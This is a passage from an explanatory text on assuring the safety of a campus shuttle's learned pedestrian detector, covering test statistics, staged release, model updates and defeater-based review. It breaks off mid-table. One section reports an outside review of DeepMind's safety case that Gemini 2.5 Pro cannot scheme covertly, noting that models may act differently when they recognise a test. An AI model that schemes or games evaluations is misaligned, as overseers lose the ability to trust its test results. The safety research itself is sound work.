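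However, the design is only as safe as its last layer. A radar that misses 1 person in 100 is far less reliable than a shutdown system that engineers can assure, and the safety of the people it misses depends on the learned layers again. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, with an assured component to select the right one. On the campus, that component could use the shuttle's position on the map to select the guard, without machine learning.

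The shuttle could, for example, slow to 5 km/h beside parked vans. With the gentle braking and half-second delay assumed earlier, it would stop within 1.1 metres, so a laser scanner that reacts to anything less than 2 metres ahead could serve as the guard. At 20 km/h, the shuttle needs 9.2 metres to stop, and a scanner that reacts to every object within that distance would often stop it for litter or for people about to step out of its way. The operator could avoid these stops by running the whole route at 5 km/h, but most passengers can walk that fast.

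## What operation adds, and what a model update takes away

A developer who has tested the detector and added a guard will probably want to start running the shuttle before collecting all 29,956 encounters that the claim requires. Operation then becomes part of the evidence. One year of 5,000 encounters without a miss supports a miss rate of about 6 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which is six times the claimed rate. One shuttle would need about six such years to support the claim itself, with no changes to the detector in that time.

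### Starting with a small fleet

In a staged release, the developer puts a few vehicles into service under tight limits and adds more only if the record supports it. Suppose the university runs one shuttle in the first year, two in the second and three from the third, and the detector misses nobody:

| End of year | Clean encounters so far | Miss rate supported | Misses in the following year if the true rate is that high |
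|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 6 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 |

The last column shows why the size of each step matters. If the university ran ten shuttles in the second year, it would have enough encounters to support the claim within about six months. But a detector that missed 6 in 10,000 would miss about 30 people in that year instead of 6. The added shuttles also have to run in similar traffic, because a clean record on one campus is weak evidence about another.

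### Finding the misses that hurt nobody

On the figures assumed earlier, only 1 miss in 5 ends in a collision. A developer who notices only collisions would therefore need about 150,000 collision-free encounters, or 30 years of driving, to support the claimed miss rate. The early stages are much more informative if somebody also records the harmless misses.

When a safety driver brakes to prevent harm, the assessor may not see whether the detector would have failed. Suppose the driver brakes 20 metres from a person whom the detector has not yet reported. The shuttle stops about 14 metres away, before the 10-metre point at which an unreported person counts as a miss under the claim, so somebody has to judge whether the detector would have reported the person by then. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*,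 discuss the same problem for a monitor that can intervene in a car's driving. They propose logging each decision with its inputs, the software version and the driving conditions, then reconstructing what would have happened without the intervention. The reconstruction depends on a model, so a cautious assessor could count every unresolved case as a miss.

The log also has to record the type of each failure. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, 50,000 decisions include two false alarms and two missed dangers, which a coarser log might show only as four failures. They found that even a deliberately cautious reading of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

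Developers sometimes instead report how often drivers take over. Zhao and colleagues consider extrapolating the trend in take-overs useful for planning, but not a basis for safety claims. Fewer take-overs could mean that the detector has improved, or that drivers have become slower to intervene.

The developer can avoid exposing anyone to the detector's mistakes by running it in shadow mode, in which it processes real images but controls nothing. Three ordinary campus minibuses, each with a driver, a camera and a laser scanner, could record 30,000 encounters in two years if each meets as many people as the shuttle. The scanner supplies the list of people, and reviewers check anyone on it whom the detector did not report. If the scanner also misses 1 in 10 of the people the detector misses, the required number of clean encounters rises from 29,956 to about 33,300. Shadow mode can't test how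 the shuttle behaves when it acts on the detector's reports, and human drivers may slow down earlier than the shuttle would, which changes the images the camera records.

### Confidence for the next period only

A university deciding whether to run the shuttle next year needs confidence only about that year, not the shuttle's whole service life. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) build a release procedure on this idea in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. A clean period justifies a limited amount of further operation, which they call the confidence horizon. If that operation is also clean, the horizon moves further out.

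The horizon comes from Conservative Bayesian Inference, the worst-case calculation used earlier for failure-free tests. It depends on the assessor's probability, before release, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. For 95% confidence that no mishap will occur, their results imply the following for one shuttle:

| Probability of no fault, before release | Further operation covered, as a multiple of past operation | After one clean year |
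|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.04 | 2 weeks |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 weeks |
| 0.82 | 1 | 1 year |
| 0.92 | 5 | 5 years |

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the argument to a system that will run for 10⁹ hours over its lifetime but for only 10⁵ hours in its first year, when few copies exist. With 95% prior confidence, 10⁴ hours of clean testing are enough to justify that first year. Operation during the first year then helps to justify the second year.

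A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for 24 months, which gives a horizon of five times that, or 600 vehicle-months. Those five vehicles would take ten years to use it up. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon lasts only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months.

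The argument has several assumptions:

- The assessor can justify the prior probability. For the detector by itself this is impossible, as explained earlier. Bishop and colleagues would base the probability on simple safety monitors in restricted places such as mines and factories, and a shuttle that creeps along at 5 km/h behind a laser scanner might qualify.
- The vehicle and its use stay the same, and past operation resembles future operation. A clean summer is not a fair sample of winter.
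- No mishap occurs. A single one removes all the confidence, and the method does not show how to rebuild it.

They also offer a version for systems that probably have some faults, in which the assessor believes only that the failure rate is very low. Its simplest form works for periods so short that a failure at this rate is very unlikely. That doesn't help the shuttle much, because at its target rate of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, the chance of a miss reaches 1% after about 100 encounters, or one week.

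Even when all the assumptions hold, 95% confidence may be too little. If the mishap is a death, that confidence level still allows up to a 5% chance of one over five years, whereas the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would allow about 0.15%.

### Who bears the risk in the first period

During the first period, the people the shuttle meets are protected only by whatever justified the prior confidence. Strigini (2025) shows how much the remaining doubt matters. If an assessor is 90% sure that the probability of a mishap is 10⁻⁷ per mission, but thinks it could otherwise be 10⁻², the average is about 10⁻³. Similarly, if there is a 92% probability that the shuttle's detector meets its claim and an 8% probability that it misses 1 person in 100, the average is about 9 misses per 10,000 people. That means four to five expected misses in the first year, compared with half a miss if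 the detector meets its claim.

In *SCSC Talk* (2022), the safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that bootstrapping from early mileage and releasing software updates in phases both expose other road users to undue risk. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that safety testing without a driver is unsafe. He suggests building confidence in the safety case instead of in the mileage.

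This objection is hard to answer for the first period, because pedestrians did not agree to take part and a clean record afterwards cannot justify the driving that produced it. Bishop and colleagues can reply that their method lets a decision maker choose the level of risk and limit the fleet accordingly, but that level still depends on the prior. For the shuttle, it makes sense to start in shadow mode, then run with a safety driver, and remove the driver only when the record and the guard justify it. A safety driver is an imperfect safeguard, since the operator in the Uber crash was looking down.

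### The record of driverless cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. At the US rate of roughly 1 death per 100 million miles, 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without a death. Strigini (2021) calculates that 100 vehicles driving continuously at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

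Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now covered almost that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its comparison with human drivers includes crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same cities. The benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

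| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. If the human rate is treated as exact, the 95% intervals for the reduction are about 85% to 99% for serious crashes and 84% to 97% for pedestrian injuries. Waymo's own intervals also account for random variation in the human data.

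The choice of benchmark adds uncertainty that these intervals don't include. Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. A 74% reduction is still large, so the correction does not explain the result.

Peer-reviewed work supports the same conclusion over shorter distances. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found reductions of 85% for serious injuries and 92% for pedestrian crashes. Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing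 of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

Waymo employees wrote much of this research, so an outside study is especially valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that people would normally report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The study compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than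 Humans. Just Not in Texas* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small.

Critics question both the crash data and the comparison with human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may explain some of the differences between cities, and its headline calls the human safety bar "way too low". The institute's president pointed out that the human drivers in the comparison include impaired and drowsy ones. Quartz (2026) reports another limit raised by analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

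The record cannot yet show much about deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. Covering that distance without a death would almost meet RAND's 95% standard, but one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The cars would need at least 2.75 billion miles to show a death rate one-tenth of the human rate. Waymo's published table does not separate deaths from serious injuries. Its mileage total also combines different software versions, whereas RAND's calculation assumes a constant rate.

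Waymo's record gives the shuttle's assessor good evidence that a vehicle with learned perception can injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. But it doesn't provide a miss rate for the shuttle's detector, which has different sensors, training data and guards. Waymo describes the crash comparison as retrospective and uses its safety case to decide whether its system is ready for the road.

### A retrained detector is a new component

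Suppose the shuttle's detector operates for three years without incident, and the developer then retrains it to recognise a new type of electric scooter. Because retraining can change every weight in the network, the three-year record is for a component that is no longer in use.

The strictest response to an update is a full retest, which would take one shuttle six years on the road for each version. If the developer updated the detector every three months, each version would encounter only 1,250 people, and a record with no misses would support a miss rate of about 1 in 417.

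Replaying old recordings is much faster than collecting new mileage. If the developer kept 29,956 complete encounters out of training, and they still represent campus traffic, the new version can be tested on all of them within days. Old mileage is therefore useful for testing even when it no longer counts as a track record. However, the recordings show how the shuttle moved under the old version. If the old version reported a person at 25 metres and the shuttle braked, the recording may contain no images from 10 metres away. If the new version has not reported the person by the end of the recording, reviewers cannot tell whether it would have done so in time. The encounters that the old version missed are also the most useful for retraining, but once they are used for that, they can no longer serve as a test.

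An approach that takes less work combines regression tests, which check that the new version still does what the old one did, with a change-impact argument about what the update could affect. The developer runs both versions on the same recordings and has people review only the encounters where they disagree. If the versions disagree about 40 of 30,000 encounters, those 40 contain every miss that the update introduced or removed. The developer then has to explain why the update would not introduce misses in encounters that were not recorded. For a neural network this explanation is weak, because a small addition to the training data can change the network's outputs in unrelated scenes. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to learned systems might move the failure rate up and down without reducing it over time.

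The FDA offers a third approach for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. The US Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for devices with AI two years later. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. Other significant changes need a new review.

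A plan for the shuttle might allow retraining on new daytime images from the same campus, with the same camera and network design. It could require a test with no failures on 29,956 recordings the developers have never seen, no loss of performance for partly hidden people, and a month in shadow mode. The plan would not cover driving at night.

With such a plan, the assessor judges the procedure once instead of each new detector, so the tests must be strict enough for every version that might pass. Repeated testing gives bad detectors more chances to pass by luck. If 12 successive updates all have a miss rate just above the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 46%, even with an independent test each time. The plan should therefore limit the number of updates or make the test stricter, and require new recordings at intervals.

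### When old mileage may still count

The assessor could give the old record partial credit instead of requiring a full retest or reusing the record in full. This requires good reasons to believe that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate the credit for an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The claim is that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the previous winter raises it to 89.9%.

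In this example, 1,000 old scenarios count as much as about 120 new ones. Each additional old scenario helps less, because the assessor's prior beliefs limit the result. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so an assessor should not use the same ratio for a retrained detector.

The best evidence that an update is no worse would be a comparison of the two versions on encounters that neither used in training, with separate results for the groups in which the old version was weakest. Keeping the camera, computer and guard unchanged also helps. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if conventional safety subsystems account for most of a vehicle's safety, its overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. But an update can change which people the detector misses. Suppose the radar guard failed in 10% of the old version's misses.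 The new version might miss fewer people, but if the guard fails in 50% of those misses, the detector's miss rate would have to fall to a fifth of its old value just to stop joint failures from becoming more frequent. After each update, the developer therefore has to measure again how often the guard fails when the detector misses someone.

### What should suspend acceptance

Even without an update, acceptance should depend on what happens in service. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) treats the continued validity of an assurance argument as uncertain and calls for developers to refine the argument continuously after deployment. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, include a post-deployment phase in their safety case template. They note that ISO/PAS 8800 includes monitoring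 in service, while AMLAS focuses mainly on development. The developer and assessor still need limits that suit the particular system, and they should agree on them before release, so that neither is tempted to choose limits that excuse a bad result.

A third miss by one shuttle within a year should suspend acceptance, because three misses in a year would count heavily against the claim, as shown earlier. If the true rate were ten times the claim, the third miss would come after about seven months on average. The limit has to rise with fleet size. With three shuttles, a limit of three misses a year would suspend a detector that exactly meets its claim in about one year out of five, so a limit of five would be more suitable. An injury should suspend operation immediately, until investigators know whether the detector contributed.

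Misses must come from the same vehicles as the mileage or encounters they are divided by. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but cautions that the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the mileage only from California. If the campus log included the shadow-mode minibuses' encounters but only the shuttle's misses, the miss rate would look too low.

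Drift is a gradual change in the inputs or in the detector's performance, and late reports can reveal it before the detector misses anyone. Suppose that in testing the detector reported 1% of people only when they were less than 15 metres away. The shuttle meets about 96 people a week, so one late report a week is normal. Five or more in a week would happen by chance only about once in five years, so this is a reasonable threshold for bringing back the safety driver while engineers investigate. The developer should also compare the kinds of encounter with the original traffic survey each month. If people carrying boards from a building site make up 1% of encounters and the tests included none, the assessor no longer has grounds to rely on the tested miss rate for the whole campus.

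Acceptance should lapse, regardless of the number of misses, when the shuttle leaves the operating domain in the claim, for example in heavy rain, on a road outside the map, after the end of 2027 or with a replacement camera of a different type. A brief departure, such as a shower, may require only a safe stop and a restart in dry weather. Repeated departures that the shuttle failed to recognise are more serious, because part of the operating record then comes from conditions that the claim excludes. Returning to an earlier version of the detector restores the old acceptance only if the conditions for that version still hold. If the building site caused the misses, the earlier version may miss the same people.

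## Looking for what would defeat the argument

The limits for suspending acceptance take effect only after the detector has missed someone or conditions on the campus have changed. An assessor can find some of these problems earlier by trying to refute the safety case before the shuttle carries anyone. Some critics reject safety cases because the people who write them look for whatever confirms that the system is safe. Having someone else look just as hard for defeaters, the specific reasons why the argument might be wrong, partly answers that criticism.

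The review has six steps:

1. Restate the top claim so that evidence could refute it.
2. Check whether each claim follows from the claims beneath it.
3. List the defeaters.
4. Look for evidence that would confirm or remove each one.
5. Build the strongest case for the opposite conclusion.
6. Record the doubts that remain, and who accepts them.

The shuttle's claim has already been through step 1.

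### Checking the logic

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want the steps of a finished argument to be deductive, so that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. In current practice many steps are inductive, which means the lower claims support the upper one without guaranteeing it. Doubts about such a step are easy to overlook because nobody has written down what is missing.

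The shuttle's argument had three subclaims: the detector met its target in the test, the test encounters resemble real ones, and the shuttle runs the tested version. All three could be true and the top claim still false. For example, the test encounters might resemble real ones in light, weather and clothing but include nobody carrying a large board. To make the step from the subclaims to the top claim deductive, the developer has to add a "side claim" that the test and the campus do not differ in any way that affects the miss rate.

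This side claim states explicitly the step that a learned component leaves unproved, and it needs evidence of its own. No traffic survey could establish it completely. Bloomfield and Rushby allow an inductive step where a deductive one seems impossible, but only if the developer acknowledges the gap and gives it special attention.

### Listing the defeaters

A defeater can undermine the evidence or contradict the claim. If the reviewers of the test video overlooked half the misses, the test no longer justifies the claim, although the claim may still be true. Bloomfield and Rushby call this an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log with three misses in one year.

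Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, collected examples from published safety arguments and sorted them into seven categories, including logical fallacies, changes in the conditions of use and invalid evidence. They word many of their defeaters as "unless" clauses. For instance, the wind is within a drone's limits unless the training data for a machine-learning model left out the local winds around tall buildings. The same wording works for the shuttle:

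| Claim | Unless... | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The detector met its target in the test | the list of encounters came from the detector's own log | Compare the list with a laser scanner's |
| The test encounters resemble real ones | few of them involve people stepping out from behind vans | Compare the share with the traffic survey |
| The shuttle runs the tested version | its computer skips images when it overheats | Repeat part of the test on a hot day |
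| The claim holds throughout 2027 | building work pushes people onto the road | Ask for the university's building plans |

The taxonomy is based on only six safety arguments, and Gohar and colleagues warn that relying on published examples may reinforce known patterns and miss new ones. An assessor can use the taxonomy to help look for defeaters, but not to prove that all of them have been found.

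Bloomfield and Rushby also propose a rule for when the search may end, which they call the indefeasibility criterion. Somebody must have dealt with every identified doubt, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. Small doubts may remain if somebody has examined and consciously accepted them. But an argument cannot meet the criterion while there may be serious doubts that nobody has thought of. That possibility never quite disappears for a camera that will film a whole campus, so a strict reading would reject any argument that relies on the detector alone. A guard makes the criterion easier to meet because fewer doubts about the detector can then change the decision.

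### How much a passed test should count

A passed test is strong evidence only if a bad detector would probably have failed it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare the probability of the result if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the detector gets through 29,956 encounters without a miss. To calculate a ratio, the assessor needs a specific miss rate for each possibility, say 1 in 100,000 if the claim is true and 1 in 5,000 if it is false:

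P(no misses, if true) = (1 − 0.00001)^29,956 = 0.741

P(no misses, if false) = (1 − 0.0002)^29,956 = 0.0025

likelihood ratio = 0.741 / 0.0025, or about 296

The assessor multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. An assessor who gave the claim a 10% chance before the test (odds of 1 to 9) would now give it about a 97% chance (odds of about 33 to 1). The ratio is much lower if a false claim would be only slightly false. For example, it is about 15 if the alternative is a miss rate just above 1 in 10,000.

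The calculation also assumes that the test was sound. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the list of encounters came from the detector's own log, in which case any detector would have passed. The two probabilities become

if true: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.741 = 0.754

if false: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.052

and the ratio falls to about 14. The same assessor would now be only 62% sure of the claim.

More testing cannot fix this, because a bad detector would have at least a 5% chance of passing a test of any length. The ratio can therefore never exceed 1/0.05, or 20. Another six years without a miss would lower it to about 11, because such a long clean record would be a sign that something was wrong with the list. Checking where the list came from might take an afternoon and could restore the ratio to 296.

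Asking how a bad detector could have passed also exposes loose wording. Bloomfield and Rushby note that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way do not count. The test report should therefore state that the detector handled 29,956 encounters in succession and that there were no other failures. For most reviews, they suggest that assessors judge the probabilities as low, medium or high instead of calculating them.

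### Arguing the opposite

A counter-case is an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write it, since that team may think of doubts that the developer would not. The team has an advantage because it needs only one strong defeater.

Suppose the team discovers that only 60 of the shuttle's test encounters involved people stepping out from behind vans. These make up 2% of encounters on the campus, so the test should have included about 600. A detector that missed 1 in 20 of these people would have about a 5% chance of detecting all 60. In service it would miss five of them a year, ten times the claimed rate for all pedestrians together. The developer can no longer claim that the test rules out a detector this bad, although the team has not shown that the shuttle has one. The developer could test several hundred more such encounters,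 or make the shuttle slow down beside vans.

### Keeping the doubts on record

Eliminative argumentation extends Goal Structuring Notation with a symbol for defeaters, so they appear in the diagram of the argument. Beneath each defeater, the engineers either argue that they have dealt with it or mark it as a residual risk.

In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues used this method on the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from damage by its own beams. One of their claims is that a graphite block will safely absorb a beam that has to leave the machine. The defeater is that an intense beam could overheat the block. They answer it by citing the block's heat capacity and a rule that no experiment starts while the block is at a potentially unsafe temperature.

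Four people built the 506-element argument from public documents in 91.9 days of work. CERN's experts confirmed all the defeaters that the documents had not covered, and added only a handful. The trial's conditions were favourable, though, because three of the four worked for a company that specialises in assurance cases and had audited parts of the system before. The protection system also works mainly by comparing measurements with limits, so its engineers could write down what it should do, which nobody can do for the shuttle's detector.

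A diagram has little room for the history of a doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate record for each defeater. It states who raised the doubt and their expertise, what prompted it, which version and component it concerns, and why it matters. It also describes the response and its limits, the remaining risk, and what should reopen the question. The record keeps challenges the team rejected, so that a later reviewer can see why.

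Before anyone accepts a remaining doubt, the assessor should estimate its size. Suppose more tests still leave a 5% chance that the detector misses 1 in 20 of the people who step out from behind vans. That adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 expected misses a year, half of what the claim allows for all pedestrians. The person who accepts this risk should have the authority to slow the shuttle down or take it out of service. On the campus that would be a named university officer, not the engineer who trained the detector.

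### Which doubts more evidence can reduce

Some doubts shrink as the encounters accumulate and others do not. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd separate them with a scale of four levels that they take from the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to the shuttle, it looks like this:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
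| 1 | Chance events | Whether a detector that meets its claim will miss someone this year | Nothing removes it, but a known rate lets the operator plan for it |
| 2 | A statistical estimate | The miss rate after 5,000 encounters without a miss | More encounters |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the tests cover people behind vans | Different evidence, such as a safety analysis or targeted experiments |
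| 4 | How the system and its surroundings work | What a pedestrian can look like | A simpler task, tighter limits on use, or long observation in service |

A convincing argument needs low uncertainty at all four levels. Many test reports cover only level 2, where a confidence interval looks precise even if the encounters came from the wrong conditions. In the likelihood calculation, the 5% doubt about the list of encounters was at level 3, so no amount of driving could remove it.

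Burton and Herd apply the scale to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. They place the incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian at level 4, where assessors can make only qualitative judgements. Their main remedy is to change the requirement so that the system must detect every obstacle, human or not, which is roughly what the shuttle's radar guard does.

They are less hopeful about monitors for unfamiliar images. Dedicated tests, including some with synthetic data, would help show whether a monitor works. But unfamiliar images are rare and hard to define, so the doubt extends to levels 3 and 4. No one knows in advance how many of the detector's failures come from such images, either.

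### SMIRK on a real road

SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system described earlier, is useful for practising this procedure because Borg and colleagues published its complete safety case. Its pedestrian component passed in the simulator, missing about 3.2% of verification images against a limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues make no claim about real roads, so the defeaters below do not undermine their conclusion, but they do apply to any attempt to extend it.

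The most serious possible defeater concerns the anomaly detector, the second network that rejects images unlike those in training. It caused most of the misses by rejecting images in which the pedestrian detector had correctly found an unfamiliar figure. Real people filmed by a real camera probably look even less like the training images, so on a real road SMIRK might reject most of the people its pedestrian detector finds and not brake for them. Developers could check this safely by running both networks on recorded video. The 3.2% is almost no help in settling the question, because SMIRK would have achieved it in the simulator whether or not it can recognise real people (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

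Another defeater is that the verification set contains many images but only three people. Even if they were a random sample of the public and the component handled all three acceptably, an assessor could conclude with 95% confidence only that it handles at least 37% of people acceptably (0.37³ is about 0.05). The average miss rate may also hide a failure on one of the three. If each appeared in equally many images and all the misses involved the same person, the miss rate for that person would be 9.6%, above the limit.

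A real road may also have many more partly hidden people than the simulator did. The pedestrian detector missed 22% of them in the internal tests, so if a third of the images showed partly hidden people, those misses alone would exceed the 7% limit. Even a detector that meets this per-image limit might not let the car brake in time. More images from the same simulator would not settle any of these doubts.

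### The outside review of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety case

Reviewers of a general-purpose model may not know where the system begins and ends. In a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025, the company's researchers argue that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They reason that to do this a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini did too badly on test tasks to have these abilities.

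Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months, or four person-months. Robin Bloomfield, who co-invented Assurance 2.0, helped design the review, so it is not an independent test of the method.

Much of what the reviewers needed was missing from the published documents. They could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had intended it only as research. The case did not define severe harm, so they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They did not know whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has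 185,000 employees. They also did not know which tools, memory and human checks would surround the model. They drew up their own description of the system, with 11 components. DeepMind's tests had covered only one of these, the language model.

They also found important premises without adequate support. DeepMind's researchers assume that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Their diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They offer two counterexamples:

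- In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike failure is a counterexample to the premise as written. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so it is a weaker example than they suggest. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could narrow the premise to deliberate sabotage, but it would then need evidence for the narrower premise.

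The test results were also weaker evidence than a reader would expect from the number of tests. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini performs poorly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in actual use. General-purpose models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a possibility that DeepMind's researchers had listed themselves but not ruled out.

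The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, arguing that the tests cannot justify the conclusion, that nobody has shown that human oversight is strong enough, and that testing a model is insufficient without assurance of the organisation that builds and runs it. These counter-cases show that the published argument does not rule out Gemini causing severe harm, not that Gemini would cause it.

DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review includes no reply from the company. One could object that the reviewers judged what may have been a research paper by the standards of a deployment decision. They acknowledge that they applied those standards, call the case unusually explicit, and attribute its gaps to the state of the field.

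The reviewers may not have needed four person-months to reach their verdict. When they first read the case separately, before any structured analysis, they already saw that it was incomplete, and their combined notes contained many of the later objections. If they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back then and asked for the missing description of the system.

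## How reliable assessors are, and whether confidence can be calculated

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found serious gaps on a first reading, but nobody knows how many they missed. The number of missed gaps is unknown for almost every assessment. Very few studies have measured how often assessors overlook a flaw in an assurance argument, and there seems to be no controlled study that used a case for a learned component.

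### Two reviewers and three safety cases

The most informative study, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, is small and old. Two of its authors separately read three real safety cases and noted every flaw they found in the reasoning. The first case supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. Reviewer A flagged 15 flaws and reviewer B flagged 18, but they agreed on only four of the 29 different flaws.

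One flaw concerned pilot training. The case gave four premises for the claim that the training design was valid, but only one was about validity. The other three were that parts of the training programme had a specification, which doesn't show that the training would work.

The overlap between two reviewers can indicate how many flaws both of them missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. Here, A had already found 4 of B's 18 flaws. If that share also holds for all N flaws in the document, then 15/N = 4/18, and

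N = 15 × 18 / 4 = 67.5

This suggests about 68 flaws, of which the reviewers missed 39. But the estimate is unsafe, because the case used one faulty inference 15 times. B flagged it every time, while A flagged the first few instances and then ignored the rest. Other ways of counting the repeats give very different totals:

| Treatment of the repeated flaw | A | B | Shared | Found by either | Estimated total |
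|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the reviewers recorded it | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 | 68 |
| A gets credit for every repeat | 26 | 18 | 15 | 29 | 31 |
| All repeats count as one flaw | 12 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 48 |

The two reviewers may therefore have found 43%, 93% or 31% of the flaws. They agreed only on the repeated inference. Each found two ambiguous passages, and all four were different.

Capture-recapture also assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If a document contains ten obvious flaws that both reviewers find and ten subtle ones that neither finds, the formula gives a total of ten.

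The other two cases gave mixed results. In a case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, A found two flaws and B found none. A also flagged a third step, but both later agreed that its reasoning was sound. In a preliminary case for managing all of Europe's air traffic, A flagged 10 flaws and B flagged 8, with 4 in common, which gives an estimate of 20 flaws in total. Both noticed that the arguments covered each region separately and left out what happens when one region's controllers hand an aircraft over to the next.

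A study of two people cannot establish a general error rate. These two were not experts in aviation or nuclear waste, and they judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe. But the study shows that one careful reader can miss a lot that another will notice.

### The kinds of flaw they found

Greenwell and colleagues went on to compile a list of 33 fallacies that are likely to appear in safety arguments. Several of them could easily occur in the shuttle's case:

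| Fallacy | How it might appear |
|---|---|
| Arguing from ignorance | Nobody has reported a missed pedestrian, so there were none |
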